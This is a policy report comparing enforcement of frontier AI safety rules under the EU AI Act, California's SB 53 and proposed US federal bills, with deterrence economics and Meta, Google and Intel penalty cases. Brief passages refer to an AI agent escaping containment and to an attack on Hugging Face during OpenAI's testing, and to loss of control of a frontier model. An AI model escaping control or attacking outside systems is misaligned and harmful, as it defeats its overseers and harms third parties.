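Without such a tip, the AI Office relies heavily on what a company hands over. Articles 91 to 93 give it no power to enter a company's premises or seize records. An evaluation through a software connection can show what a model can do, but not whether staff ignored an alarm during a test. The Commission must also decide how hard to press American companies while their government threatens to retaliate against EU technology rules.

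### How the European design differs from California's

The EU sets the duties itself and gives a regulator the power to check whether companies comply. SB 53 instead requires a company to follow its own framework and leaves enforcement to a prosecutor.

| | AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the safety standard | The Act, with detail in a code drafted by independent experts | The company's own framework, on ten required topics |
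| Models covered by the main safety duties | Presumed above 10^25 operations, plus any the Commission designates | Above 10^26 operations, if the developer has over $500 million in revenue |
| Power to examine models | Yes, including source code | None |
| Power to restrict or withdraw a model | Yes | None |
| Who imposes the penalty | The Commission, subject to appeal | A court, if the attorney general sues |
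| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why it matters where the standard comes from. In California, the argument was about what OpenAI's own framework meant. Under Article 55, the Commission could ask whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and loose wording in the framework would not be a defence.

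The Commission would still have to decide what "adequate" means for a technology that even its developers struggle to measure, and defend that decision in court. A prosecutor enforcing a clear promise in a company's framework would have a simpler task and need much less technical knowledge.

California also gives the public more information. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own rules only because those rules were public. In Europe, companies send the full documents to the AI Office, which must protect trade secrets. The code requires companies to publish summaries only where this is necessary to deal with systemic risks, so the AI Office may be the only outsider able to notice that a company's framework is weak.

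## Would US federal law strengthen or displace state enforcement?

Federal law could either strengthen or displace state enforcement, but Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026, so the California, New York and Illinois statutes still stand. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give the federal government stronger powers over AI developers than any state has, but would stop states from enforcing their own rules on much the same subjects. President Trump has tried to restrain state AI laws by executive order, with limited effect.

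### How preemption works

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by stating in a statute which kinds of state rules it displaces. Courts can also find preemption where nobody could obey both laws, where the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose, or where Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for state regulation.

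A federal law can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal rule were a floor, but if it were a ceiling, the state could not act against a company that reported on the tenth day. A state attorney general cannot sue under a law that Congress has displaced, even if federal officials never enforce the replacement.

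### Trump's executive order and its task force

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. Five months later Trump acted without Congress, issuing Executive Order 14365. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. Commerce was also to deny part of its broadband funding to states with such laws, and other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.

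The attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026. The Department of Justice memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) quotes Trump's complaint that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". CBS News reported that the task force's members come from several parts of the department, including its Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office.

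The executive order doesn't cancel any state statute. It instructs federal officials, and a president has no general power to repeal state laws. *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, by the law firm Baker Botts, contrasts the order with the Airline Deregulation Act, which Congress passed. The order can affect a state law only if Commerce refers that law to the task force, the Justice Department sues and a court rules against the state. Until then, companies must obey the state law.

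The funding threat has legal limits too, because Congress controls federal spending. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities without authority from Congress. But a threat can influence state legislators even if it would fail in court, since fighting it takes time and the state may need the money.

The first target was Colorado, which had passed a law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI-assisted decisions that disadvantage protected groups. xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month. The department argued that the law forced companies to discriminate, violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. This appeared to be the federal government's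 first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Colorado had repealed the law by July (Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). The lawsuit may have contributed to the repeal, though some Coloradans were already trying to amend the law. In August the department backed xAI again, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026).

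The task force does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. Its argument against Colorado's law would not help against SB 53, which does not address discrimination. The government could argue instead that California is unlawfully regulating interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a similar challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs.

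In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, which the order could not do. Its legislative framework says states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. The framework would let states keep general laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

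### The federal bills of 2026

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws, but the text did not distinguish this from preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Safety groups objected, and on 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

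In September Reuters reported that Senate majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating their own bill with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. They had not published any text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Senate draft, as reported |
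|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Publish a safety framework and submit to checks by a licensed outside organisation | Publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, with yearly audits | Design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (a "duty of care") |
| Regulator | Commerce Department, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Negotiators disagreed over who should run safety tests |
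| Sanction | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million for defying an emergency order | Government power to block a model's release, subject to challenge in court |
| Effect on state law | Displaces laws that specifically regulate AI development, for three years | Displaces rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, with no end date | Overrides state AI laws |

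#### What the FRONTIER Act would add

SB 53 largely lets companies decide what goes in their safety frameworks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and have the Under Secretary review them every year. A framework as loosely worded as xAI's might then break the law.

The main duties would apply to any frontier developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. This would cover well-funded companies with modest sales, which SB 53 mostly exempts. Companies above $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were good enough and whether they had followed their own rules. At least every six months, the organisation would send its report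 to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften the findings first.

The bill counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Unlike SB 53, this sets a real standard, but it would be very hard to apply. Nobody has a reliable way to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of an engineered pandemic, and a company could justify great risk by predicting enormous benefits.

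Companies would have 72 hours to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one was hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 apparently did not require it to do.

Penalties could also be much larger. Because each day of a continuing violation counts separately, a company that disregarded its framework for a year could owe $365 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that the same daily formula in the June draft could sometimes be more lenient than state law, because the states do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day.

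The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. Anyone who wilfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The federal government could then make companies keep the promise they made at Seoul to hold back dangerous models.

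#### What the states would lose

The bill would forbid states to adopt or enforce any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers about risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. The bill's wording is less clear. California could argue that obligations already in force are not "new", and courts generally give a statute's text more weight than its sponsors' summary. A company would reply that the word "enforce" makes sense only if the ban covers existing laws.

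If the company were right, there could be up to a year in which neither California nor the federal government could penalise a developer for breaking its framework. The ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while developers would have a year to publish their first federal framework.

Under the federal bill, states would keep their generally applicable laws, so California's consumer protection and nuisance suit against OpenAI could probably continue. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably also survive, because they fall outside the three subjects. SB 27, the Californian proposal to cap computing power for AI research, may survive too, even though the federal bill would block AB 1, which only adds auditors. That would be an odd result, because the federal bill is meant to spare companies from burdensome state rules and AB 1 is the milder proposal.

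State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and could sue under the federal act. But they would have to notify the Justice Department, and a federal suit over the same violation would pause the state's case. The state could resume its case if the department dropped its suit without a binding resolution, but it might not be able to if the department settled, even cheaply.

#### Prospects after the midterms

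The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced, and Thune and Cruz will no longer control the Senate's agenda. Trump could still veto a new bill. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

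On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow (Targeted News Service). The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for a broader bipartisan bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Both plans would reportedly keep stronger state laws in force. Someone would then have to decide whether a state law is stronger if, for example, it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents but defines them more narrowly.

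Both sides of this debate have put money into politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Another safety group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

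### A voluntary test and a compulsory order

The federal government has also dealt with frontier models directly, through both voluntary arrangements and mandatory orders. In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for certain developers to give the government access to models before public release, so that agencies can assess national security and cybersecurity risks.

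On 12 June, by contrast, an export control directive restricted access to two Anthropic models. Existing law lets the government limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, so it needed neither a new statute nor a promise from Anthropic. Congress has exempted most such decisions from ordinary judicial review.

Export control is therefore fast but has few safeguards against misuse. The Institute for Law & AI, which apparently calls this episode the "Fable incident", argued that the government needs a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate" way to address the risks of the most advanced models. It called the June House draft the best attempt so far, but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

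The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have to justify a final order in writing, and the developer could demand a hearing and then go to court. An official who wanted to avoid these steps might still use export controls by citing a different reason, such as keeping a technology from a foreign rival.

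### One rule or several enforcers?

Supporters of a single national rule want to reduce the cost of complying with many different state rules. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called for uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). A developer generally sells the same model in every state, so it makes little sense for each state to test it separately. The federal government also has classified intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks, and the Commerce Department already employs AI safety researchers. Even some state enforcers want federal rules, and in September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked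 AI*, 2026).

For frontier safety, the patchwork of state laws is not yet very costly. The three state laws are similar, and they largely exempt the start-ups that the Justice Department is particularly worried about in its memorandum. The patchwork argument would be stronger if twenty states passed laws with different definitions and audits.

The states' main advantage is speed. California's law took effect while Congress was still debating whether states should regulate AI. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling" and stop states from addressing new harms. States can also move quickly in court. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that eight attorneys general filed coordinated suits on 14 October, accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing.

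States can also act when the federal government is unwilling. In September Todd Blanche, the US attorney general, said of new AI laws, "We don't need it" (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). His department would bring the federal cases under the FRONTIER Act. It has shown some interest in AI enforcement, and in November it created a separate task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). But a department can prosecute criminals who misuse AI without suing a developer that ignores its own safety framework.

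Congress could write one set of duties and let any state attorney general enforce it. This would give companies a single set of rules, which is the main aim of uniformity, while keeping many enforcers, which is part of the case for the states. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this, but it lets the Justice Department take over a state's case. Without that provision, a federal government reluctant to enforce the law could not block states from doing so, though companies might face several suits over the same failure.

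## How large must a penalty be to change what a large firm does?

If a firm weighs costs against benefits, a penalty deters it only when the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule divided by the chance of punishment. For a leading AI developer, the penalty might have to be billions of dollars. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too small unless a court counted thousands of violations, and even the European Union's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover might not be enough.

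### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, argued that explaining crime requires no special theory of criminals. People break a law when they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money differently. The same reasoning applies to a firm deciding whether to skip a safety test. With allowances for delay and reputation, skipping the test does not pay if

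p × F × d + R > G

where:

- p is the probability that an authority catches the firm and makes it pay;
- F is the penalty;
- d is a discount for delay, between 0 and 1, because a fine due in several years costs the firm less than one due today;
- R is the expected loss of reputation, for example from customers who leave;
- G is what the firm gains from the breach.

In Becker's model, the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity only to offenders who like risk, although people with experience of the courts often make the claim without that qualification. A firm indifferent to risk cares only about the probability of punishment multiplied by the fine, and a cautious firm would worry more about a rare but enormous fine than about a likelier, smaller one with the same expected value.

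Raising fines costs a government less than catching more offenders, which takes more investigators and judges. In theory, a government could therefore punish very rarely but very heavily. Becker noted that judges and juries may then be unwilling to convict.

### A worked example

An AI developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes, and 3% of its annual revenue is $1.5 billion. Suppose it could gain $500 million by skipping a required test and releasing a model early, and it put the chance of punishment at one in five. To deter it, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million divided by one-fifth, or $2.5 billion, before counting the effects of delay and reputation.

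| Law and method of counting | Penalty | Expected cost at one in five |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $200,000 |
| SB 53, 2,500 violations | $2.5 billion | $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act (not passed), one violation lasting a year | $365 million | $73 million |
| California's Unfair Competition Law, one million violations at $2,500 | $2.5 billion | $500 million |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | $300 million |

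Under SB 53, better detection would not deter this firm if the court found only one violation, because even a firm certain of punishment would still gain $499 million after paying the fine. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine would deter the firm if the chance of punishment rose above one in three, so hiring more investigators might achieve as much as raising the cap.

Delay raises the penalty needed to deter the firm. If it would pay the fine four years later and discounts future costs by 10% a year, the penalty must exceed about $3.7 billion. An expected loss of $200 million in business from damage to its reputation would leave only $300 million for the fine to offset. The AI Act's maximum fine would just offset that if the firm had to pay at once. The loss of business also depends on detection, because a breach that nobody discovers doesn't damage the firm's reputation.

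How a court counts violations can matter more than the penalty for each one. If a court counted each day of a breach as a violation of SB 53, the total would take nearly seven years to reach $2.5 billion. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court could quickly reach a million violations by counting every misled user, but would probably never reach that number by counting misleading documents.

Courts also rarely impose the theoretical maximum. In 2017 a judge found that Dish Network, a satellite television company, had been careless about telemarketing rules for years. The maximum penalty was over $727 billion, but the court ordered Dish to pay $168 million, less than one four-thousandth of that (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019, *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons*). Judges consider a firm's good or bad faith, the injury to the public and the firm's ability to pay, among other things. A well-advised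 firm will base its calculation on the penalty it expects, which may be far below the statutory maximum.

The condition is only a rough guide to real decisions. No firm knows its chance of punishment precisely, and a manager whose bonus depends on a launch may care little about a fine imposed after they leave. Some breaches involve no decision at all, as when staff fail to notice that an agent has escaped.

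### When the harm exceeds everything the firm owns

A firm cannot pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Steven Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because a court can take no more. Shavell shows that people and firms in this position engage in too many risky activities and take too little care.

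A hypothetical AI developer is worth $100 billion, and its model has a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A $1.5 billion safeguard would halve that chance, saving the public $10 billion on average. If the law makes the firm pay for any harm it causes, the firm can still lose only the $100 billion it is worth. The safeguard therefore saves the firm only 1% of that on average, or $1 billion, so the firm doesn't buy it. Larger damages would not change its decision, because a disaster would already bankrupt it.

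Negligence law gives the firm a stronger incentive, as Shavell points out, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If the safeguard counts as reasonable care, the firm will install it, because doing so removes its entire expected liability of $2 billion. But a firm worth $50 billion would still refuse, because its expected liability would be only $1 billion.

A rule that applies before any harm occurs avoids much of this problem, because the penalty needs to reflect the cost of the precaution rather than the cost of the disaster. Suppose a regulator requires the safeguard and can punish a firm for leaving it out, whether or not a disaster follows. The firm saves $1.5 billion by disobeying. If the chance of punishment is one in five, a penalty above $7.5 billion would deter the firm, which can afford to pay that amount.

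The largest technology companies can pay for a lot of damage. Meta's 2025 profit was about sixty times SB 53's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic property damage. The judgment-proof problem is more serious for smaller developers with very capable models, and for the worst disasters, such as an engineered pandemic, which could bankrupt any company.

Shavell considers several other remedies. Compulsory insurance would make a firm pay for the risks it creates, but it improves safety only if insurers can observe how careful the firm is. An insurer that could not tell a well-contained AI experiment from a badly contained one would charge both developers the same, and each would have less reason to be careful. Legislators could require a minimum level of assets, but this would exclude some small firms that could cover their expected losses but not the worst case. They could also make a parent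 company liable for its subsidiary, so that a rich firm could not avoid liability by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets.

Safety rules also have weaknesses. A regulator may require the wrong precautions, and a firm that complies pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it may still release too many dangerous models. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, the first favours liability, because developers know more about their models than regulators do. The limits on a firm's ability to pay and the chance that it escapes a lawsuit favour regulation, at least for catastrophes. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use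 of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

### Facebook's first order and the $5 billion penalty

American authorities have penalised Facebook, now Meta, several times for misleading users, so its history is a rough test of the theory. In 2011 the FTC accused it of, among other things, making private friends lists public and giving apps far more personal data than it had told users. Facebook settled, and the resulting consent order became final in August 2012. The order barred it from misrepresenting how it protected privacy and required a privacy programme and an outside assessment every two years.

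The order made a second offence much riskier for Facebook because the FTC could then seek fines, which it usually cannot do for a first offence. In *Statement by FPF CEO Jules Polonetsky*, Polonetsky calls for the FTC to be able to fine first offences too. By 2019 the maximum fine had reached $42,530 per violation, or $42.5 billion for a million violations.

According to the FTC (2019), Facebook was already breaking the order four months after it became final, when it removed a disclosure from its main privacy page. The disclosure had warned users that apps used by their friends could obtain their information. Facebook announced in 2014 that it would end this sharing, but allegedly continued it with some developers until at least June 2018.

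The FTC opened its investigation in March 2018, after news reports that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from millions of Facebook users. PricewaterhouseCoopers had been assessing Facebook's privacy programme while the violations took place (Chopra, 2019, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*). The potential penalty was very large, but for more than five years Facebook had little reason to expect one.

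In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit. Its shares rose nearly 2% when the news leaked, adding about $10 billion to its market value, according to MIT Technology Review. The magazine attributed the rise to the fact that the settlement left Facebook's advertising business alone. In April, when Facebook disclosed that it expected a large fine, its shares had risen about 6%, or roughly $40 billion, according to Euronews (2019).

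These rises do not prove that the fine was painless. In April investors were also reacting to growth in users and advertising revenue. By July they already expected a fine of several billion dollars, so the price probably rose because they were relieved that nothing worse, such as a limit on data collection, had been imposed.

The commissioners disagreed about whether $5 billion was enough. Chopra thought it was less than Facebook's legal exposure and complained that the majority cited no analysis of what the company had gained. He noted that in 2012 Google had paid the FTC more than five times its unjust gains. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Facebook's $5 Billion Privacy Fine Almost Certainly Too High* argues that Facebook was highly unlikely to have earned close to $5 billion from the alleged misconduct.

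Under Becker's condition, a fine can exceed the gain and still be too small to deter. If Facebook had put the chance of punishment at one in five, a $5 billion penalty would have deterred it only if it expected to gain less than $1 billion. Simons and his colleagues in the majority replied that a court would almost certainly have awarded much less, after years of litigation.

The 2019 settlement does not seem to have ended the problem. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2023), the FTC alleged in May 2023 that Meta had repeatedly violated both the old order and the new one, and proposed barring it from profiting from data on users under 18.

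### The 2026 settlement with the states

On 26 August 2026, eight days after a trial began in California, Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion to settle claims by 51 attorneys general. They had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children, collecting data from children under 13 and lying about safety. Meta denied wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement hours after the parties filed it, according to Ruwitch (2026).

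Reports of the most Meta could pay under its child-safety settlement range from $16.7 billion to $18 billion. About $12.7 billion is guaranteed, in annual instalments over ten years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Meta's $17 billion child-safety settlement is the biggest tech payout ever*). Meta owes the other $5.3 billion of the higher figure only if TikTok and YouTube accept similar restrictions and pay matching sums. If the guaranteed instalments are equal, each is about $1.3 billion, or 2% of Meta's 2025 profit. At a discount rate of 5%, the ten instalments together are worth about $9.8 billion today.

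The payment was so large partly because the states could count so many violations. Before the trial, Meta warned that the states' method could in theory produce penalties of $1.4 trillion, close to the company's market value. The states' lawyers had suggested that about $200 billion was more realistic. Meta settled for less than a tenth of the lower figure, but a law that capped penalties at a few million dollars could not have put it under such pressure.

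The settlement also changes Meta's products. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main requirements, which include:

- a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which only a parent can lift;
- a default block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., also under parental control;
- no notifications during school hours or at night, by default;
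- a response within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content;
- an independent auditor who can take concerns directly to the attorneys general;
- a ban on false or misleading statements about safety features.

If rival platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block lengthens to nine hours. Meta argues that teenagers restricted on one app will move to another. Anthropic made a similar argument when it made its promise to pause conditional on what its competitors do. Unlike Anthropic's promise, Meta's weaker limits stay in force for five years even if its rivals refuse, and a court can enforce them.

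It is too early to tell whether the settlement will change how Meta behaves beyond these terms. The states sued in 2023, so even this unusually large case took about three years to produce new safeguards.

### Sanctions other than fines

Fines have an economic advantage over prison and most other punishments. As Becker observed, a fine transfers money from the offender to the public, with no loss except the cost of collection, whereas prison harms the offender and also costs taxpayers money. Other sanctions are most useful when a realistic fine would be too small or the firm could not pay it.

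An injunction can require a precaution without anyone having to estimate what the firm gained by omitting it, but its value depends on its wording. Chopra objected that the 2019 order required Facebook to document privacy risks but not to reduce them. He compared this to telling carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of installing them. The majority answered that the FTC could get only what it could win in court or negotiate, and that limits on data collection were a matter for Congress. Meta's new night block is much easier to check than a duty to consider children's sleep. Similarly, a court could more easily enforce an order to keep OpenAI's riskiest experiments off the internet than an order to assess the danger of each one.

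A limit on release takes away what the firm broke the rule to get. If our imaginary developer gained $500 million by releasing its model a month early, holding the model back for a month would cost it roughly the same. If the chance of punishment were one in five, the suspension would have to last about five months to offset the expected gain. Legislators would not need to guess the right fine, because the cost of the delay rises with the value of the model. But a suspension also hurts customers who depend on the model, and a ban on release alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

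Outside monitors mainly raise the chance of detection. Facebook's first FTC order showed that hiring one is not enough, particularly if the firm pays the monitor and supplies most of the evidence. The 2019 order therefore required the assessor to gather and test evidence independently, and let the FTC approve or remove the assessor. Meta's new auditor has broad access to information and can contact the attorneys general directly.

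An order can place duties directly on the executives who make a firm's decisions. Under the 2019 order, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had to certify every quarter that the company complied with its privacy programme, and could face civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate. Chopra considered this useful but limited, since Zuckerberg had to confirm only that the company had followed the required procedures and that he knew of no serious breach. He also objected that the settlement released executives from liability for past violations. The majority thought that naming Zuckerberg as a defendant would have put "optics over substance".

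According to KQED, Chopra later said Facebook had been willing to pay more to keep Zuckerberg's testimony out of the investigation. If that is right, the company preferred paying part of a record fine to having one executive questioned under oath. A law could similarly require an AI developer's chief executive to certify that the company had run every test in its safety framework. SB 53's civil penalties apply to the developer, not to a named executive.

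### Over-caution and the cost to shareholders

Very large penalties can make firms too careful. A developer that might lose billions over an ambiguous rule could delay a useful medical model, or avoid studying dangerous behaviour in its models because prosecutors might use the results against it. Becker wanted governments to minimise the combined cost of offences, of catching offenders and of punishing them. He did not think they should try to prevent every offence, because preventing some costs more than it saves.

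The risk that a large penalty will discourage lawful activity depends on the rule. A company can avoid a penalty for failing to report an incident by reporting it, so even an enormous penalty should not discourage much lawful activity. The same penalty for failing to take "adequate" precautions is more likely to cause excessive caution, because nobody knows exactly what is adequate. Legislators could reserve the largest penalties for clear duties and deliberate breaches, and treat honest misjudgements more leniently. Some excess caution may be worth accepting when a mistake could kill thousands of people.

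Another objection is that shareholders pay the fine although executives made the decision. Meta's investors raised it in court. They sued Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, seeking billions of dollars to reimburse the company for fines and legal costs, and settled in July 2025, according to AP's *Settlement reached in investors’ lawsuit against Zuckerberg, other Meta leaders*.

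The usual reply is that shareholders also receive the profits from a breach, so a fine takes back money they should not have had and gives them a reason to choose directors who will obey the law. Shareholders have less power to do this at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg's special voting shares give him control and other investors can do little except sell. The case for holding executives personally responsible is therefore strongest at founder-controlled companies.

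## How can a well-resourced firm delay or defeat enforcement?

Fines deter less when a firm expects to pay them late or not at all. A firm with enough lawyers can usually postpone a penalty for years, and it sometimes gets the penalty reduced or cancelled. Google fought a €2.42 billion EU fine for seven years before losing, while Intel got rid of more than three-quarters of a €1.06 billion fine after fighting it for sixteen years. In the United States, a company can also challenge the law itself by arguing that a duty to publish safety information violates its freedom of speech.

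### What money buys at each stage

An investigation usually begins with a demand for documents. The company can object that the demand is too broad, or that some of the documents are confidential advice from its lawyers. In May 2020 the European Commission ordered Facebook to hand over internal documents containing certain search terms. Facebook replied that the terms would also catch irrelevant private material, such as employees' medical details. That October the president of the EU's General Court, which hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions, partly suspended the order until the two sides had a procedure for sensitive papers. The court rejected Facebook's challenge in May 2023, three years after the demand. At the same stage of a case, California complained that OpenAI had answered its subpoena with blog posts and redacted messages.

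The company can also look for mistakes in how the regulator ran the investigation. In 2018 the Commission fined the chipmaker Qualcomm €997 million for paying Apple to use only its chips. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022, partly because the Commission had not kept proper records of its meetings and calls with other companies. An AI regulator that talks informally to a developer's rivals or former staff could make the same mistake.

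Expert evidence matters most when the law uses a word like "adequate". A regulator that calls a developer's safeguards inadequate has to rebut the people who built the model, who may rely on their own tests, as OpenAI did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. An outside expert would need time and access to the model to challenge those results.

A regulator that spends five years on a case against one company has fewer people to investigate others, so it may reasonably settle for less than it thinks it could win. The FTC majority defended Facebook's $5 billion settlement partly by pointing to the years of litigation it avoided. A company with a reputation for fighting can therefore get better terms without going to trial.

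### Google Shopping and Intel

If the case does not settle, the company can appeal. Two EU competition cases show how long an appeal can take and how much outcomes can differ.

| | Google Shopping | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission objected to | Google ranked its own price-comparison service above rival services | Intel gave rebates to computer makers that bought most or all of their chips from it, and paid some to delay products with a rival's chips |
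| Start of the case | Formal opening in November 2010 | Complaint from its rival AMD in 2000, formal charges in July 2007 |
| Fine | €2.42 billion in June 2017 | €1.06 billion in May 2009 |
| First court ruling | General Court upheld the fine in November 2021 | General Court upheld the fine in June 2014 |
| Later rulings | Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024 | Court of Justice sent the case back in September 2017, General Court annulled the fine in January 2022, and the Court of Justice confirmed this in October 2024 |
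| Fine that remained | €2.42 billion | About €237 million, under a new decision |

The Google case lasted almost fourteen years, and the Commission took nearly half of that time to impose a fine, which Google then appealed. The Commission spent much of 2012 to 2014 negotiating over three sets of changes that Google offered, then abandoned the talks after competitors objected. Foundem, the British price-comparison site whose complaint helped start the case, closed in 2016.

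Google gained less from delay after the decision. An appeal to the EU courts does not automatically suspend a fine, but the Commission accepts a bank guarantee instead of cash, which Google provided, and charges interest if the company loses. Google also had 90 days to change its search results or face further penalties of up to 5% of its daily worldwide turnover. It changed them in September 2017, though rivals complained that the changes were not enough. The appeal gave Google a chance of cancelling the fine, but it had already gained years of extra traffic during the slow investigation.

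Intel argued on appeal that an equally efficient competitor could have matched its rebates, so they might not have harmed competition. The Commission had tested this in its decision but maintained that it did not have to. In 2014 the General Court agreed and saw no need to examine the test closely. The Court of Justice ruled that the General Court should have considered Intel's criticisms of the test. When the General Court did so, it found errors in the Commission's calculations. It annulled the whole fine because it could not tell how much of it related to the rebates.

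Intel did not win completely, because the courts did not overturn the finding that it had illegally paid HP, Acer and Lenovo to delay or restrict products containing AMD's chips. The Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for those payments in 2023, and the General Court cut it to about €237 million in December 2025, roughly twenty years after the payments. The Commission had to repay the original fine, which Intel had paid in 2009, and Intel claimed about €593 million in interest.

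Intel and Google could both afford to litigate for as long as they liked, so wealth does not explain why Intel won and Google lost the Shopping case. Eight days after that loss, the General Court annulled a separate €1.49 billion fine against Google over online advertising. The Commission had made real errors in its case against Intel, and appeals exist to correct such errors. But a smaller company with Intel's arguments might have run out of money before a court accepted them.

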